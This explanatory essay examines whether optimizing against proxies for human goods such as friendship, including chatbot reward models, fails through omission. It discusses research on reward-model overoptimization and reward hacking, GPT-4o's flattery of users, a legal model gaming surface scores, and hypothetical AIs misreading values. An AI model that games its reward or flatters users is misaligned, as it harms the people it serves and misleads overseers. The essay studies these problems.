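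Other tests suggest that models are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *TasteVal* (2026), where the problem is fixed and the results can be measured, the best model beat the human experts.

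*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a much larger experiment. Language models read a field's papers up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people in the field published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from machines rated those ideas lower than the human ones. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for the chance of success. The experts gave their lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, even though these might have been good ideas that everyone had missed.

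A judge swayed by presentation would have missed most of that gap. These tests concern research, and a model might judge friendships better, since people write about them far more. But the tests are a reason not to assume that a model that gives sensible everyday advice can also judge what is worth having in a new case.

### When an optimizer searches for high scores

Companies routinely train chatbots against a judge that was itself trained on human choices. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The reward model only approximates human preferences, so the chatbot can score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

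Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They could then optimise against a small model and use the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

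In one version, a language model wrote n answers to a question and the small reward model picked the one it scored highest. As n increased, the small model's scores went on rising. The large model's scores, which counted as the truth, rose at first and then fell. This formula fitted the results well:

True gain = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The number α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's mistakes outweigh that benefit. Suppose the lonely man's chatbot drafts many replies to each message and sends him the one with the highest score. The results below use made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

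| Drafts to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

He does best when the chatbot chooses from about 150 drafts. If it chooses from 24 million, the reply it sends is no better on average than its first draft, even though the reward model scores that reply highest.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring, though both were tiny by current standards.

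Random mistakes would not normally make the true score fall. Suppose the measured score is the true score plus bell-shaped noise that is unrelated to it. Picking an answer with a higher measured score then always brings a higher true score on average, but the true score rises by less than the measured score. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, the true score rises by half as much. Since the true score did fall, the small models' mistakes can't have been like this. They may have been concentrated among the answers with the highest scores, as edge instantiation would suggest.

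*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how such mistakes escape notice. A model produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a strange one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, but the reward model scores the strange one highest because of an irrelevant feature. In a normal sample, the reward model looks useful because it ranks the two ordinary outputs correctly and the strange one rarely appears. Strong optimization for the reward model's score makes the strange output common, even though it has the lowest true value.

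In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the scores treated as the truth came from another model. The small models learned from that model directly, whereas real reward models learn from people, who get tired, disagree and can be flattered. The curve describes how the small models depart from the model they were trained to imitate, but can't show how far that model's scores are from what is good for anyone.

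### How much optimization is safe?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in chatbots trained directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and almost the same formula fit the results. These chatbots tended to learn to favour longer answers. Penalising length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

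*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, its mistakes do no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly. Overrating all friendships equally would be harmless for the same reason, but overrating only those with chatbots would not be.

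The amount of human feedback limits how much optimization is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true score can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

σ is how much the answers vary in true quality, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. K caps how far optimization may move the chatbot from its starting point, and corresponds to d² in the earlier formula. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization can't raise the limit and may start to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

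The second term grows very slowly. The limit is about 3.9σ when pM is 1,000 and about 5.4σ when pM is a million, so a thousand times as many comparisons allow only 38% more improvement.

The proof assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any third answer, so it leaves out the generalisation that Wentworth's hypothesis predicts. But Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments with language models, which can generalise, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The results matched the predicted growth very closely. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people.

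One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes and retrain the reward model on them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a set of plausible proxies, so that exploiting the quirks of a single proxy no longer brings a high reward. This would help a scorer whose proxies for friendship fail in different ways, but it will make little difference if a chatbot satisfies all of them.

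A scorer could also stop early, like a chatbot that chooses from 150 drafts instead of 24 million. To know when to stop, she would need to check the true score now and then. She could do this easily if the true score were another model's opinion, but it is hard to check whether a man has friends.

### Knowing what friendship is and acting on it

Being able to recognise every genuine friendship would not make a language model a good friend, or a good supplier of friends. A confidence trickster also understands friendship well, and is more dangerous because of it. Natural abstractions, if they exist, would give machines and people the same concepts without giving them the same goals.

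Training can create a gap between what a system knows and what it does. GPT-4o flattered its users, although it could presumably have explained how flattery differs from support. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about law. On 84 test questions, its scores for surface features of good legal writing rose while its accuracy fell. Most of its answers had become so long that they ran out of space before reaching a conclusion in the required form. The answers that did reach one were correct slightly more often than before, though there were too few to be sure of this, so the model may have known as much law as it did before the training.

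Developers therefore have to connect the knowledge to the behaviour. They can use the model as a judge and train another system to satisfy it, but the second system may learn behaviour that the judge wrongly approves. Or they can train the model to act on its own understanding by rewarding it for doing so, but then they need a way to tell when it has.

Optimists can reply that this connection need not be perfect. A chatbot that mostly imitates how decent people treat each other isn't searching through 24 million replies, and Barnett and colleagues could point out that its behaviour has been recognisably human so far. On this view, a model's grasp of friendship is most useful when nobody optimises very hard against it.

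### Asking people what they care about

Labels and clicks might also be the wrong data to learn from. Edelman and colleagues argue that a record of choices mixes values with everything else that affects behaviour. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from her family. Similarly, a recommender that learns from choices can't distinguish a wish for connection from compulsive scrolling.

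The proposed "thick models of value" would restrict what a system may count as a value, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. The restrictions apply to a value's form and origin, so people can still disagree about which values to hold. For example, a system might accept a standard only if it matters to someone for its own sake, which would exclude getting rich. It might also accept a new value only if the person sees it as correcting a mistake or omission in an old one.

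Their main example is a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A chatbot asks people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, and they may answer that the words should be kind or supportive. A vote would split them into two camps, and an open question might produce slogans such as "pro-life".

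Someone who watches short videos for two hours a night could be asked a similar question about the people she feels close to. If she says she can be honest with them and they notice when she is upset, a system could tell that the videos provide neither, even though her clicks suggest she loves watching them. This would be a substantial improvement on Facebook's points.

It would work less well for a counterfeit that its user approves of. The lonely man may say that what matters to him is being able to talk without being judged, which his chatbot provides. The requirement that new values correct old ones might help here. If he learned how the chatbot works, he might decide that his answer was incomplete because he also wants the listener to care.

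But the chatbot that interviews him could influence his answer. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that when people develop their values in a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell what they think from suggestions they have merely accepted. They also say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. And even with a well-structured list of what the man cares about, someone or something must still judge whether a given companion satisfies it.

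### Written guidance

Developers can also describe in ordinary language how they want a model to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution replaced an earlier list of separate principles and mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants.

Anthropic writes there that technology built to hold attention can fail the people who use it, and that it doesn't want Claude to be like this. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a person because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

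This guidance calls for something quite different from more time in conversation, and it covers the main way a companion could harm the lonely man. It relies on a comparison with a good friend rather than a definition. The comparison would be no more useful than the phrase "genuine friendship" to a system that had only the words, but a language model that already has a fair grasp of how good friends behave can apply it to many situations its writers never considered.

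Edelman and colleagues are sceptical of written principles in general, because a principle's wording doesn't settle how to apply it. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give him the answers so that he passes, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas without answering. They expect a model to decide such cases inconsistently, and they expect each correction to the instructions, such as "but be safe", to cause new problems elsewhere.

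Giving a model the reasons its developers worry about dependence should reduce this problem, since the model can then distinguish a student who wants a quick explanation from a man who has stopped ringing his brother. Some of the problem remains, because the man may be better off for talking to Claude every night, and the text leaves that to Claude's judgement. Someone also has to check whether training has worked. If developers reward answers that another model rates as caring, they may get answers that only sound caring, such as messages that always end with a reminder to see friends.

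Huang and colleagues can't settle whether the guidance works, because the conversations they studied took place almost a year before Anthropic published it. A better test would resemble Li's trial with the students. Researchers could randomly assign isolated people to versions of a model trained with and without the passage on engagement, then compare how many people in each group had someone to call six months later.

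## Does the omission problem return inside each item on the list?

Suppose philosophers agree on a list of goods that leaves nothing out. A scorer who wants to use it as an objective still has to tell an optimizer what counts as friendship, so the omission objection seems to apply again to each item:

1. To serve as an objective, a list needs an account of each good on it.
2. Each account is a finite set of conditions.
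3. Any finite set of conditions may omit one that matters.
4. An optimizer gives up whatever its objective omits.

An optimizer with a complete list may still give up something that matters within every good on it. Adding the missing condition doesn't end the argument, because the new condition has to be explained too. If the scorer adds that friends must care about each other's good, she has to explain what caring is and what is good for a friend.

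The third premise contains the word "may" because some finite accounts, such as the definition of checkmate, omit nothing. So the argument establishes only a risk of omission, but the scorer can't dismiss that risk unless she can tell that her account of friendship is complete.

### A missing good and a missing condition

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of each kind of omission. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, they imagine a superintelligence that has all of humanity's values except a preference for novelty. It finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could instil every value but one could probably also stop the AI from acting before its values were complete.

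Adding novelty to the list, as Frankena did, still leaves open what kind of novelty people value. A television tuned to static almost never shows the same picture twice, so it would score very high on a simple measure of novelty. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes what people value more narrowly, as a "steady trickle of mid-level novelty". An optimizer would need a specification of how steady the trickle should be and what scale "mid-level" refers to. A new breakfast cereal is probably too little novelty for one day, and waking up in a country where you can't read the signs may be too much.

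In their other example, they suppose that an AI cares a little about one item, "free people getting what they want", and describe several things it might do as a result. The table sorts some of these by which word the AI interprets differently from us.

| Word | How the AI reads it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nearly all life forms count about equally | A paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals |
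| Free | People may change, but the AI influences how | People gradually become what the AI prefers |
| Getting | It grants any wish, with no safeguards | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Want | Spite and vengeance count as well as love | A world full of cruelty |
| Want | The values of the 2020s count forever | Later generations can't act on what they have learned |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. A human official given the same instruction would probably not build a paradise for nematodes, because she shares most of the values that the phrase leaves out.

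### What does an optimizer give up?

The fourth premise relies on the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which an optimizer pushes every unmentioned attribute to its minimum. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that this needn't leave anyone worse off. In his example, happiness (x) and beauty (y) are the only goods, and total value is their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them:

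2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best outcome has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. People who started with 3 of each lose overall, while those who started with 2 of each gain slightly. The loss is limited because beauty can't fall below zero.

How much the lonely man could lose depends on how uncaring his companions can be. Chatbots that are merely indifferent to him may leave him little worse off than before, but he could lose more if the optimizer can also use companions that make him feel guilty for leaving, as some apps do.

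The premise also leaves out how hard the optimizer searches. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that every flawed goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization, and that a single amount is dangerous for every flawed goal. The first could be true even if a local matchmaking service with a slightly incomplete account of friendship never came near the amount that would make its goal dangerous.

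The argument also understates the problem, because an account that omits nothing can still weigh its conditions wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies optimizers whose objectives include everything people value but trade some things off at different rates. Suppose the true value of a friendship is 2a + b, where a is how much the friends care and b is how often they meet, but the scorer uses a + 2b. If a + b can't exceed 10, the optimizer chooses all meetings and no care (a = 0, b = 10), and the true value is 10 instead of 20. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, it chooses some of each, and the true value is 17.9 instead of 22.4. The same mistake loses half the value under the first limit and a fifth under the second.

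Cross and colleagues prove that the worst mistake of this kind can lead to the worst efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and values the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weightings of the two, it serves as many meals as it can and gives up satisfaction entirely.

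### Gradually or all at once?

Someone could accept all four premises and still argue that omissions inside an item are less serious than a missing good. A man might end up alone if the list leaves out friendship, but he at least gets something like friends if the list describes friendship poorly.

Whether this is right depends on how value falls as an instance departs from the genuine case. A friend who forgets your birthday is a slightly worse friend, but someone who doesn't care about you at all isn't a friend. A simple formula can represent both:

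Value of a friendship = care × (time together + memory)

Let care run from 0 to 1 and the other two from 0 to 5. A devoted friend who is always around but remembers nothing scores 1 × (5 + 0) = 5. A mindless chatbot with perfect memory scores 0 × (5 + 5) = 0. The optimizer can reduce a perfect friendship from 10 to 5 if the scorer's account omits memory, and to 0 if it omits care.

So leaving something out of the account of a good can do as much harm as leaving the good off the list, or more, because every good needs an account. A list without friendship would still include knowledge and play, but bad accounts of all three could make them all hollow.

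In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) multiply several factors to get the value of a whole future. A future might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. They also consider futures with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of the others reaches 0.48.

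Multiplying scores, so that a zero on one makes the total zero, seems more plausible for the conditions of a single good than for a list of goods. A person who never plays can still have a good life, but in a friendship, an excellent memory doesn't even partly make up for a lack of care.

### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that losing just one part of human values could make the future worthless, though he added that this isn't true of every part. He imagined an endlessly repeated day, a mind that feels it has made discoveries and found love but has done neither, and a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

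The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's observation that these are rather special kinds of small difference. In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, he reconstructs a more general argument. A slightly wrong objective may agree with the right one about familiar options, but a powerful optimizer also searches very strange ones. If the two objectives diverge on those, the option the optimizer ranks highest may be no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith thinks the argument is incomplete until someone explains when and why the objectives would diverge.

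Carlsmith also notices that this argument would apply to people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimization, many people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to each other. He thinks many people would do far better than that.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, makes a similar point on his website, TurnTrout. He wants his brother to have a good life by his brother's own values, though his care is surely imperfect. The argument seems to imply that if Turner became much more intelligent, his brother would deeply regret the result, which Turner finds "flatly wrong". This is a good reason to doubt that imperfect care always ends badly. But caring about a brother normally includes listening when he objects, and an optimizer with a fixed account of what is good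 for him has no reason to listen.

Cross and colleagues make part of the dispute precise. Suppose the scorer rates 1,000 possible relationships from 0 to 1, using at least three different ratings, and the optimizer's ratings mostly agree with hers. If she considers none of them perfect, one wrong rating can guarantee disaster, because the optimizer might rate the worst relationship 1. If she considers 200 perfect, disaster is guaranteed only if the optimizer misjudges all 200 and gives the worst its highest rating, which takes at least 201 errors. With fewer errors, the worst relationship might still tie with a perfect one, and the optimizer could choose it because it takes fewer resources.

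When the possibilities vary continuously, a set of ratings can match hers arbitrarily closely on average and still be disastrous. Cross and colleagues prove this by adding a thin spike to the ratings at the worst outcome. They admit that such ratings are not very natural, and their proof doesn't show how often training would produce them.

Value would fall gradually if the optimizer's ratings were close to hers everywhere. If no rating were off by more than 0.05, the relationship it rated highest could be at most 0.1 worse than the best. According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal summary of the research, some conditions of this sort rule out the worst outcomes, but developers probably can't guarantee them, because one small region of error can violate them.

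### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war and a restored natural world. They argue that even this future could lose most of its possible value through a mistake its inhabitants don't notice.

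One such mistake would be to act on the wrong theory of well-being. If list theorists are right, a future filled with happiness machines that have no autonomy or growth might lose almost everything of value. A future rich in friendship and knowledge could, if hedonists are right, waste resources that would have supported more bliss. Hedonists and list theorists give similar advice today because what makes people happy usually also brings them goods such as friendship, but a very advanced civilisation could supply happiness and these goods separately.

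Much of their case for a narrow target concerns scale. On views where value keeps growing in proportion to resources, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. They find that most plausible alternatives are demanding too, often because a tiny proportion of bad things can spoil the total. They admit that some views are less demanding, but consider them less plausible.

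A future can fall far short of the best without being hollow. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that the joy and freedom in a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one would still be entirely real. Likewise, the man's weekly chat at the bus stop is real friendship, even though it is worth little.

A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, gives the example of aeroplanes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet powered flight is common because engineers aimed at it. The comparison is encouraging, but engineers can see when an aeroplane fails to take off, whereas a hollow friendship may satisfy everyone who checks it.

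### Can the other goods fill the gap?

One item on a list may cover what the account of another leaves out. The deceived businessman lacked both his family's love and knowledge of his own life. If important knowledge is on the list, an optimizer loses points for deceiving him even if its account of friendship omits sincerity. This reply denies the fourth premise as it applies to a single account.

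Including knowledge on the list would discourage some deception, but an optimizer could avoid the penalty for lost knowledge by telling the truth. A lonely man who knows exactly what his chatbot is has lost no knowledge but still has no friend. The optimizer might also accept a small loss of knowledge for a large gain in its friendship score.

The goods on a list may also occur separately. A world could contain both of Yudkowsky's minds, one that enjoys discoveries it hasn't made and one that makes discoveries without enjoying them. A list that has pleasure and knowledge as separate items, and whose account of knowledge doesn't require a conscious knower, would count both goods as present in this world, even though nobody in it enjoys a real discovery. A hybrid theory would require someone to enjoy the discovery itself, but it would still need an account of what counts as a discovery.

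### Would it help to know why the goods are good?

Fletcher distinguishes theories that list what is good for us from theories that explain why it is good. He illustrates the difference with the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, and divine command theory, which explains what makes an action wrong. We could use an explanation to decide cases that nobody had thought to list, which gives us a way to deny the third premise.

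Suppose friendship benefits us because another mind knows us well and is glad we exist. This explanation excludes the mindless chatbot, so the list doesn't need a special clause to do so. It also suggests that copying the conscious companion a thousand times adds little at first, since the copies all know the man in the same way.

But the optimizer would then look for whatever fits the explanation and takes the fewest resources to make. This might be a minimal mind that has read the man's file and is glad he exists, so the scorer would have to explain what knowing someone well requires. Existing explanations have similar gaps. Perfectionism, for example, bases well-being on human nature but, as Fletcher notes, still lacks a correct theory of human nature.

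An explanation is still an improvement, because one principle is easier to examine than a separate account of each good. But a mistake in the principle could affect every item on the list.

### Pointing instead of defining

A scorer could deny the first premise by telling the optimizer to pursue whatever people mean by friendship. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be hopeless to try to identify every human desire and fix its weight forever. They believe people could in principle build an AI that understands what humans are trying to do and is motivated to help. With such an AI, the scorer would not have to define friendship or decide how much it matters compared with play.

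They doubt that anyone can do this with current methods. The AI would need the right idea of who counts as humanity and of what people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. Its idea of "wiser" could easily leave something out. The lonely man might become dissatisfied with his chatbot after learning how it works, or become devoted to it after a year of advertising. The AI would have to recognise that only the first change made him wiser. And if people have not yet decided what they mean, as with the thousand copies, there may be no settled meaning for the AI to find.

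The best feature of this proposal is that it can leave people some control. If the man says he meant something else, an AI trying to do what he means has a reason to change course. Yudkowsky and Soares think it even more important that an AI let people modify it when they discover a mistake, but they expect this willingness to be hard to preserve as AI becomes more capable.

### Leaving the choice to people

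People could also keep choosing among instances themselves. The optimizer might improve the buses, open a hall for clubs and introduce neighbours to each other, and the man would decide whom to see again. This too denies the first premise, because the optimizer wouldn't need an account of friendship to provide a hall. It also suits friendship, since most people become friends partly by choosing each other.

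The difficulty is deciding what should earn the optimizer points. If it earns points when people accept what it offers, it will offer things that are hard to refuse, much as a social media feed does. If it earns points for the number of options, it can offer a thousand brands of chatbot. A scorer who wants worthwhile options has to explain which options are worthwhile.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people in the future might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they are highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. We could not then detect the problem from what they freely chose. But people choose reasonably well between a pub quiz and an evening at home when nobody has designed either to be irresistible. Leaving the choice to people is therefore most useful when the optimizer has little influence over what they want.

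### Is the regress vicious?

Each account of a good contains words that need accounts of their own, which could lead to an infinite regress. Some infinite regresses are harmless. Every whole number has another after it, but you can count to ten without counting them all. A regress is vicious if you have to complete it before you can begin. If everyone needed someone else's permission before giving permission, nobody could give it.

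The regress of accounts is harmless for people. The nurse with two close friends became friends with them without a definition of friendship. If one of them began to flatter her or borrow money, she could think about it then, without having settled every possible case beforehand.

A maximiser that has only a written objective is different, because the scorer would have to finish the account of each good before switching the maximiser on. The argument therefore counts against giving a maximiser a definition, but it doesn't show that friendship, knowledge and play are the wrong goods or that a list of them is a bad theory of well-being.

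A list theorist's answer would still be empty if she dismissed every hollow case as not "genuine" friendship and could tell us only that genuine friendship benefits people. She would then be claiming only that friendship is good for you when it is good for you. She can avoid this by explaining why a case is hollow without assuming that it doesn't benefit you. For example, she can say that a false friend doesn't care about you, which is true whether or not his company does you any good.

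An unfinished list can also be useful. A mother who wants her son to have friends, learn things and play is using one. If he befriends someone who only wants his bicycle, she can discourage it without first revising her definition of friendship.
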